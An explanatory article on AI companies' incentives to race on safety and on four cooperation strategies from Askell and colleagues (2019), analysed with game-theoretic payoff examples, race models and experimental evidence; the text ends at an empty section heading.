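# How AI Companies Can Cooperate on Safety: Correcting Misconceptions, Joint Research, Shared Oversight and Common Standards

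## What does it mean for AI companies to cooperate on safety?

AI companies cooperate on safety when each keeps up an agreed level of investment in making its systems safe, expecting its rivals to do the same. They still compete for customers, researchers and scientific firsts. Without such cooperation, a company that spends months testing a system may lose ground to one that skips the tests, and if every company fears this, they may all spend less on safety than they would like. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and proposed four strategies to address it. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

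### Frontier companies and responsible development

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Frontier AI companies, also called "labs", train these models.

Because the best models keep improving, a definition of "frontier model" has to specify how far behind the leader a model can be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes itself in *Our mission* and defines a frontier model there as any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests for dangerous abilities. A company can therefore have a frontier model without having the best one. The Forum deliberately chose a wide definition to include more companies than the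 one or two in the lead.

Askell and colleagues define responsible development by two conditions. First, the risk that a system causes harm must be low enough that most people would tolerate it given the severity of the harm, which means very low for irreversible catastrophes. Second, the evidence for that risk estimate must be acceptable, so a company that released an untested model would fail this condition even if the model turned out to be harmless. The definition covers accidents, deliberate misuse and wider effects on society, such as job losses or a greater chance of war. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility comes in degrees and treat it as a yes-or-no matter only to keep the argument simple. They do not say who decides what most people would tolerate, so two companies could claim the same standard and behave quite differently.

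### What it costs

To show that a system is reliable, companies have to spend money on collecting and cleaning data, testing the system before and after release, studying its likely social effects and sometimes doing new technical research. Safety can also make a product worse in other ways. For example, capping a self-driving car's speed makes it safer but slower. Some products never reach the market. A company that declines to build a facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties gives up the revenue, and a company that abandons a research project for failing a safety test loses the money it has already spent.

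Delay is probably the most contentious drawback, because the harm it does to a company depends on how much the company would gain by being first. An early entrant may patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who later find it a nuisance to switch, and get first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. But Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants have advantages too. They can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and enter when the market and the rules are clearer. Some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If that held for AI, companies would gain less from speed and feel less pressure to cut safety work. Askell and colleagues' 2019 analysis is explicitly about the more pessimistic case, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

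Company leaders in 2026 talk as if they were in the pessimistic case. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced on 30 November that his company had delayed a new model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had an obvious interest in making the sacrifice look large, but if two companies are three months apart, a six-week delay is half of that gap.

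### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Companies in most industries don't need to cooperate with their rivals to sell reasonably safe products. Buyers pay less for dangerous products, courts make manufacturers pay for injuries, and regulators set minimum standards. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a public summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues, notes that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers, courts and regulators may all put less pressure on AI companies than on companies in other industries.

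Customers have no reason to pay extra for a safer AI system if they can't tell that it is safer. Modern AI systems are harder to judge than conventional software because they are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data, and even specialists struggle to explain their decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail is dangerous when a single failure might be catastrophic, as it might be in a system that controls a power grid. Companies can also misjudge their own models, and a developer that overestimates its model's safety will spend too little on testing without intending to cut corners.

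Even a well-informed buyer may not care about harm to other people. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could lengthen their stopping distance. Such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as the cars' owners, but the pedestrians have no part in the sale. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Askell and colleagues see the same pattern in software that courts use to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. If the software is biased, the harm falls mostly on the defendant rather than on the court that bought it.

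Liability law exists partly to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but it works only when the responsible company can be identified and is able to pay. When people lose trust in what they read online because so much of it is machine-made, the harm is real but spread over millions of people and hard to pin on one developer. A disaster might also cost more than the responsible company is worth. Because a company can lose no more than everything it has, a catastrophe costing ten times its value is no worse for it financially than one that just bankrupts it. Courts also act after the event, so if one company's systems suddenly leapt years ahead of all others, which Askell and colleagues treat as a speculative possibility, a lawsuit could come too late to influence anything.

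Regulation can act before harm occurs, and an industry may profit from it. OpenAI notes that airlines benefit commercially when governments investigate accidents in detail. But a regulator who knows far less about a system than its developer does may set rules that are too strict or too lax, and the rules may go out of date quickly. Companies can also move to another country. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was little regulation aimed specifically at AI. Governments have added some since, but in November 2026 Amodei was still urging Congress to require risk assessments and to let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* compares how the US handles the safety of AI and cars. Government engineers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the results and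 set national standards, while the US government has relied largely on voluntary tests for AI models.

These arguments give reason to expect too little spending on safety, but they do not measure a shortfall, and Askell and colleagues say only that existing incentives "may" be insufficient. Askell and colleagues do not believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in their analysis. Founders and employees have consciences, which mostly push towards caution, so the assumption yields something near a worst case. They also warn that people who treat companies as pure profit-seekers may help to make them so. At least one executive agrees that competition can weaken safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it "very real" that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety in turn so as not to fall behind. He thinks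 that competition to be seen as responsible can counteract it.

### The four strategies of 2019

If outside pressure is too weak, and if the companies themselves would prefer a safer industry, they have a reason to bring it about together. Askell and colleagues derive their proposals from an analysis of what each company stands to gain or lose by cooperating. The proposals are:

1. Promote accurate beliefs. Researchers, companies and others correct mistaken views, for instance that safety risks can be ignored or that rivals' interests conflict more than they really do, and make it widely known which concerns the rivals share.
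2. Do research together. Companies pool ideas and resources on problems whose solutions would be useful to many of them, such as methods for verifying what a system can do or defences against fake audio and video.
3. Open development to oversight. Companies show outsiders enough of how they build and release systems for others to trust their claims, while holding back private data, trade secrets and anything easy to misuse.
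4. Reward high standards. Governments, customers, funders and the industry itself make careful conduct pay and careless conduct cost, by means of praise and blame, money, law or privileges such as early access to new computing hardware.

Askell and her co-authors call these strategies "robustly desirable", meaning that each should help in at least one respect and is unlikely to do much damage in the others. They leave the details to later research and experiment. They worked for a company in the race, so they saw the pressures they described up close and perhaps also had a stake in remedies that the industry could run itself. In OpenAI's summary, Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark wrote that they expected legal and political mechanisms to play an important part, so they were not offering cooperation as a replacement for law.

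### Cooperating without ceasing to compete

Here, as in the work of Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it lets its investment fall below that level. The terms don't cover the company's prices, features or overall pace of research.

In one of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, a company has built an image recognition model that performs very well, but its engineers have not yet tested it adequately in real conditions. The company fears that a competitor will take the market first, so it defects by releasing the model anyway, hoping that its limited in-house tests were enough. If both companies had cooperated, each would have finished its tests before release, and they would still have competed for the same customers with products that worked. An agreement to divide those customers or fix the price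 would be the kind of collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent, and it would do nothing for safety.

Real cases are less clear-cut, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Companies can invest a little more or less in safety, and may let this work slip without noticing. Rivals may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. One form of cooperation, an agreement to slow the development of more capable models, comes close to limiting competition itself.

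### Who is involved

The main American AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments published on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google develops its Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, also train large models, while Nvidia is best known for the chips that much of the industry uses. The White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.

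The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit founded in 2023 through which AI companies develop safety practices, support research and share information, mainly about the largest risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies fund the Forum through their fees, so it is not an independent check on them.

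Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside a company, do the checking by testing its models or examining its safety practices. One of the best known is METR, a research non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete on their own.

The British and American governments run their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release and has £66 million a year. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it appears in older documents as CAISI or, earlier still, the US AI Safety Institute. It works through voluntary agreements with companies,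 and in May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. América TeVé reports that the centre receives only $10 million a year. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

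In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Within days, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that development needs to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Two of the field's fiercest competitors were now saying publicly that they wanted a more careful pace, and each would lose ground if it slowed down alone.

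## Why would companies that want safety still invest too little in it?

A company may sincerely want a safer industry and still join a race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that cuts its safety work improves its own chance of finishing first and gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but their systems are riskier. The cuts could continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

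This is a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Some collective action problems benefit the public, such as price wars, which lower prices for customers. A race to the bottom on safety is more like pollution, because people outside the industry bear much of the harm.

### The two-company game

Askell and colleagues reduce the problem to two companies. Each either cooperates on safety or defects. What a company gets depends on both choices, so there are four possible payoffs:

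| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

The company doesn't know what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when its expected payoff from cooperating is the larger one:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose that cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator (a > c) and defection is the better reply to a defector (d > b). Rearranging the inequality then gives the minimum trust the company needs:

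p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Here d − b is what the company loses by cooperating when its rival defects, and a − c is what it gains by cooperating when its rival also cooperates. The larger the possible loss relative to the possible gain, the more confident the company has to be that its rival will cooperate.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that encourage a company to cooperate:

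1. High trust: it is more confident that its rival will cooperate (p rises).
2. Shared upside: it expects more from mutual cooperation (a rises).
3. Low exposure: it expects to lose less if it cooperates alone (b rises).
4. Low advantage: it expects to gain less if it defects alone (c falls).
5. Shared downside: it expects mutual defection to turn out worse (d falls).

Footnote 43 of their paper appears to swap b and c. In that footnote, the incentive to cooperate grows as c rises and b falls, which contradicts both the inequality in footnote 42 and the list of factors.

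The payoffs are the company's own estimates, so others can change them by changing the company's actual incentives, as a fine does, or by correcting its beliefs about them. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a company sees that its rival now has more to gain from cooperating, it has more reason to expect cooperation, and its own willingness to cooperate may then reassure the rival. Distrust can also build on itself in this way.

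### A worked example

Let a = 8, b = 0, c = 9 and d = 3. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the rival cooperates, the company gets 9 (c) by defecting and 8 (a) by cooperating. If the rival defects, the company gets 3 (d) by defecting and 0 (b) by cooperating. Each company does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 3 when they could have had 8. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because even a company that was certain its rival would cooperate would defect.

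If defecting alone carries a penalty of 3, perhaps because customers leave for the more careful rival, c falls to 6. Each company now does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, and the formula gives a threshold of 3 / (2 + 3), or 0.6. Two companies will both cooperate if each thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so, and both will defect if each thinks it is less likely than that. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Askell and colleagues regard it as easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma because raising trust can be enough to produce cooperation.

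Supporting a company that cooperates alone makes cooperation easier still. If a government promised such a company a contract that raised b from 0 to 2, the threshold would fall to 1 / (2 + 1), or one third. The company could then cooperate even if it thought its rival was more likely to defect than not.

A penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies when both companies defect. Customers can punish a careless company only if there is a more careful one to switch to, so their penalty may disappear when everyone defects. A fine can still apply when both defect. If it took 3 from every defector, c would be 6 and d would be 0, and a company would cooperate if it saw any chance of its rival cooperating.

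### When mutual defection is a disaster

The result changes if a = 8, b = 0 and c = 9 as before, but mutual defection is a disaster, with d = −2. This might happen if one careful company's defences could contain the other's mistakes, but nothing could contain the mistakes of two careless companies. A company facing a defector now does better to cooperate and get 0 than to defect and get −2. Facing a cooperator, it still prefers to defect and get 9 rather than 8. Cooperating is therefore better when 8p > 9p − 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p < 2/3.

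In this game, the more a company trusts its rival to be careful, the less willing it is to cooperate, because it can leave the work to the rival. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each company cooperated with a probability of two thirds, neither would have a reason to change its behaviour, and they would both defect at the same time in one case out of nine.

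In general, trust encourages cooperation only if a + d is greater than b + c. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the exception in their footnotes, but it deserves more attention because a severe shared disaster is what worries many people about advanced AI. A penalty is the more reliable remedy in this example. If lone defection again carries a penalty of 3, so that c = 6, cooperation is the better choice whatever the rival does.

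The risk of a disaster doesn't always reduce the incentive to race, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to human-level AI in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to move. The same thing happens in the table of payoffs if a catastrophe is equally likely whatever a company does. Subtracting 10 from every payoff in the original example gives −2, −10, −1 and −7, and defecting still gives a company the higher payoff. Executives may be terrified of a disaster and race anyway if they believe that their own restraint wouldn't make it less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The outcome depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage and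 the harm from an AI that nobody controls.

### Which strategy changes which number

The four strategies of 2019 are attempts to change these five numbers. Askell and colleagues connect each strategy to the factors roughly as follows:

| Strategy | What it can change | How |
|---|---|---|
| Promote accurate beliefs | p, a and b up; c and d down | Companies learn that the risks are real, that their interests overlap and that their rivals know this too |
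| Do research together | b up, c down | Shared solutions to safety problems make careful work cheaper, so skipping it saves less |
| | a and p up, d down | Joint projects make the common benefits concrete and show who is working on what |
| Open development to oversight | p and b up, c down | Companies can check each other's claims, and have less to fear from hidden carelessness |
| Reward high standards | all five | Praise, money, law and access to hardware reward cooperators and punish defectors |

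If companies become more open step by step, Askell and colleagues add, each has less to gain by cheating at any one step.

Nearly every strategy affects nearly every number, so the table can't show which one to try first, but the worked example can help. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company's promises to behave well achieve nothing by themselves because they raise only p, and in a game of Chicken they may backfire. The payoffs have to change, and legal penalties change them most directly. Companies can also set up penalties for themselves through industry bodies, as the American nuclear industry has done.

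Cooperation is also harder when companies are unequal. The leader in a race might expect a payoff of 9 from racing and 8 from mutual cooperation, while its weaker rival expects 1 from racing and 8 from cooperation. Cooperation would raise their combined payoff from 10 to 16, but the leader would refuse because it would get less. Askell and colleagues point out that bargaining can help. The weaker company could give the leader 2, leaving the leader with 10 and itself with 6, both more than they would get from racing.

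### How rivals, hostility and information change the risk

The game has only two companies and two choices, so it can't show how the danger grows as more companies enter or as they grow more hostile to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

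Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth es to the team, so its expected gain is εes/μ. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

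Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
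| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether if they know neither their own capability nor each other's. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge. In a similar spirit, OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI before it did.

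More surprisingly, knowing how capable rivals are can make teams less careful. Teams without this information hedge, whereas a team that knows it has a close rival may sacrifice a great deal of safety to stay ahead. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead is dangerous. AI development could still be opened to oversight, because the information in the model is about how capable the teams are, while the openness that Askell and colleagues want is mainly about how carefully companies work. A company could let outsiders examine its tests without telling its rivals how close they are.

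Even openness about capabilities may reduce risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead makes victory far more likely.

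Two economic models from 2026 treat the racers more like companies with budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. This result is stronger than the one Askell and colleagues describe, in which winning is still barely worthwhile.

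*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research into greater capability. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a rule gave all three the same research share, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

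Gan argues that labs rush because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because each wants to win the commercial prize. Removing the prize first would eliminate over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk, but this share depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference.

These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how much the model's labs wanted the prize until they raced at that speed. The model doesn't show whether real labs are racing. It suggests that if they are, competition for first place may be doing more harm than their indifference to a shared risk.

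### Why companies may spend safer technology on speed

When competition discourages safety, making safety easier to achieve can fail to help, for much the same reason that a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that compete to use a technology whose failure would harm both. Each state chooses whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better, and whether to use a powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better.

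Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 10% chance. A state thinks the powerful version is too dangerous and uses the weaker one. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 5%, and the state decides that the advantage is worth it and switches. Successful safety research has therefore raised the risk of disaster from 1% to 5%. Stafford and his co-authors call this risk compensation. Once the state has switched, any further improvement in the powerful version's safety lowers the risk, and if researchers got it below 1%, everyone would be safer than at the start.

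Joint safety research may not be enough on its own because of risk compensation. When AI companies publish a better method for controlling their models, they make a given model less dangerous, but they may also make a more powerful one seem acceptable. The research still helps if companies have agreed on how much risk they will tolerate, because they then can't use all of the improvement to move faster.

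In the same model, a competitor that is far behind tends to wait, because it has little hope of winning even if it cuts corners. But if the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it may cut corners anyway, and a close race is then less dangerous than an uneven one. The model is about states, which can be more hostile to each other than companies usually are, so the danger from a lagging competitor may be smaller among AI labs.

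### What repeated play changes

AI companies release one model after another and can watch what their rivals do, which gives them a reason to behave well today. Askell and colleagues therefore expect single-round games, in which each company chooses only once, to make cooperation look harder than it is.

The original example, with payoffs of 8, 0, 9 and 3, shows how much repetition can help. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects. A company that defects gets 9 once and 3 in each later round, instead of 8 every time. If δ is the probability that there will be another round, cooperation is rational when 8 is at least 9 − 6δ, which means δ is at least one sixth. Even a fairly small chance of meeting again can therefore make cooperation rational, although it was not rational in a single round.

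This depends on the companies noticing defection. If a company can defect for two rounds before its rival finds out, δ must be at least 0.41, and longer delays raise this minimum further. Repetition also helps less if AI progress is so fast that one company might pull too far ahead for anyone to retaliate. And a company that mistakes an accident for betrayal could start an endless cycle of retaliation, which is why Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness.

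*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a richer version of repeated play, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back even without a government forcing them to, because racing would endanger their own future income. At intermediate levels of risk, either behaviour can sustain itself, so the outcome may depend on what the firms expect of each other.

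The firms do better by holding back together than by racing together only if the added danger of racing outweighs the added profit. In the model, the cutoff is the extra speed that racing allows, multiplied by the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance. If full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms could, the cutoff is a danger equivalent to a 5% chance of disaster per year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their profits. If the firms also counted the harm to everyone else, they would hold back at lower levels of risk.

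In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a model where teams choose their safety level only once. A team that chooses once can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how hard it must race, whereas firms that compete over many rounds can use it to check on each other and respond. AI companies compete over many rounds, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide, as long as nobody expects a sudden and decisive breakthrough.

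### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game, notes that unsafe play is always the better choice within a single round and that its downside comes only later.

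Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players, and the most reliable was that people were more likely to play unsafely just after their opponent had. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but despite the paper's title this evidence is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

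The result about opponents fits the idea that cooperation depends on trust, or at least on reciprocity. But the researchers found it only after their original predictions had failed, so it should be tested again. The players were not executives, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people act when their carelessness could ruin everyone.

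### Where the assumptions are weak

If late entrants do as well as early ones, c is low and there may be no dilemma. Askell and colleagues also doubt that the race has an end. AI companies may keep competing indefinitely to stay ahead, and a company with a large lead would then have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. But such a race can still be dangerous if the leading companies are close together.

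A company can cooperate partially, so it might shorten a test by a week, and then by another. If an agreement doesn't define an acceptable level of investment, the company's rivals have no clear point at which to object. *Racing to the Precipice* models partial cuts by letting the safety level take any value between 0 and 1, but it assumes that teams know exactly how safe their systems are.

Companies may not know how much safety work is enough, so they can invest too little by accident. Penalties and trust do little to prevent such mistakes, but better tests might do much more.

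Cooperation is also harder to rely on when more companies are involved. Suppose a company needs to be 60% sure of cooperation, as in the example with a penalty, and any one of its five rivals could spoil the arrangement. If the rivals decide independently, the company has to think each of them is just over 90% likely to cooperate.

### Is there a race to the bottom at all?

Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI companies really face a collective action problem. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks companies' own interests already push them towards safety. In September 2026 he argued that users won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months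 to work on safety and security, without asking any other lab to wait. He also backed independent evaluators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes his view as close to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

In terms of the two-company game, Zuckerberg claims that a is greater than c and b is greater than d. A company would then gain by being careful whatever its rivals did, so no agreement would be needed. This position is coherent. Drug companies also profit from being first, and they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and buyers have together made carelessness expensive enough. Zuckerberg believes something similar is already true of AI.

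The Muse delay is evidence for his view, since it suggests that a company can be careful even when its rivals aren't. But it is one delay at one company, and the evidence comes from an executive who would rather not be bound by an industry agreement. It also doesn't show whether Meta would have spent even longer on safety if its rivals had been waiting too, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts.

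Zuckerberg's argument about users is strongest where carelessness harms the user. People will avoid an agent that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to avoid one that helps them deceive someone else, and liability won't always make up for this. However, some of the models leave out the pressure he describes. In Gan's model, for example, the labs' payoffs don't include what they earn from customers along the way, so a lab can't lose business by being reckless.

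Zuckerberg proposes that labs devote most of their computing power to products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. He says Meta has committed to this and others can do the same. Gan's model covers a similar case, in which one lab cuts its share of research to the level that would be best for all. Its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than if every lab made the same cut.

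Amodei, who competes with Zuckerberg, has said that the race to the bottom is real, so the people best placed to know disagree. Better evidence would come from comparing how long companies test their models when a rival is about to launch and when no rival is close. The race models assume that companies test for less time when a rival is close, and Zuckerberg's single example can't settle whether they do.

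## Which false beliefs hinder cooperation, and does correcting them help?

A company decides whether to cooperate based on its own estimates of the payoffs, which may be wrong. Correcting a mistaken belief takes fewer resources than paying a subsidy or passing a law, so it is a natural place to start.

### The misconceptions of the 2019 paper

Askell and colleagues want to correct three beliefs: that companies can safely ignore safety and security risks, that gains and losses relative to rivals matter more than absolute ones, and that rivals have less in common than they really do.

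A company that sees no risk has no reason to cooperate on safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of researchers and activists who exposed biases in criminal justice software and recommender systems, which showed a growing part of the AI community the harm that careless development can cause.

A company that focuses only on relative gains can overlook losses it shares with its competitors. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion a year in a market that trusts AI, but only $4 billion if a serious accident frightened customers away. The accident would cost each company $6 billion a year without putting either behind the other, so an executive who watched only the company's rank would see no reason to prevent it. Askell and colleagues object only to an "unwarranted" focus on relative gains, because the focus is sometimes reasonable. If the leader can take most of the market,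 for example, a company's rank largely determines its profits.

Executives may also see conflicts that don't exist. One lab might assume that a rival would never share a method for detecting dangerous abilities, when the rival would gladly share it because an accident at either lab would bring stricter rules for both.

Askell and colleagues don't measure how common these beliefs are. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning publicly about the risks, so at least those two companies no longer needed to hear that the risks exist. Each may still have misjudged what the other would give up to reduce those risks.

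### Why a shared concern must become common knowledge

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation often can't begin until a shared concern is common knowledge.

Two hypothetical labs are each about to release a model. Each would rather spend two more months on tests, but only if the other waits too. Each wrongly thinks the other doesn't care about safety, so both release immediately.

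Suppose a researcher tells North in confidence that South is worried. North is now right about South, but it knows that South still thinks North is indifferent, so it expects South to release and releases too. The researcher could then tell South, also in confidence, that North is worried. Both labs would now be right about each other, but they might still release, because North wouldn't know about the second conversation and would still expect South to release. If the two chief executives instead announced their concerns on the same stage, each would see that the other had heard, and neither could still think the other was acting on the old mistake.

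In practice, companies need enough confidence that their rivals will wait, such as the 60% in the earlier example with a penalty, rather than endless layers of knowledge. Public statements can help provide that confidence. Askell and colleagues cite the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, but admit that such commitments are still abstract. Knowing that they share a worry isn't enough for North and South, because a lab can be sincerely worried and still refuse to wait two months.

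### An experiment in Saudi Arabia

The nearest experimental evidence on correcting such beliefs comes from outside AI. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) examined what Saudi men thought about women working outside the home, and what they believed other men thought. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and invited them to sessions of 30 people from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29.

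In an anonymous survey, 87% of men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered them a reward for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one.

The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. The app was chosen by 23% of the men who hadn't been told the number and 32% of those who had. Among men who had guessed too low, the information raised the sign-up rate from 21% to about 33%, while it made no difference to the others. This suggests that the corrected belief, and not just the reminder of the subject, changed their behaviour.

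Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who had received the number, 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. Similarly, 6% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1% of the others. The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to 26%.

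### Why companies may respond differently

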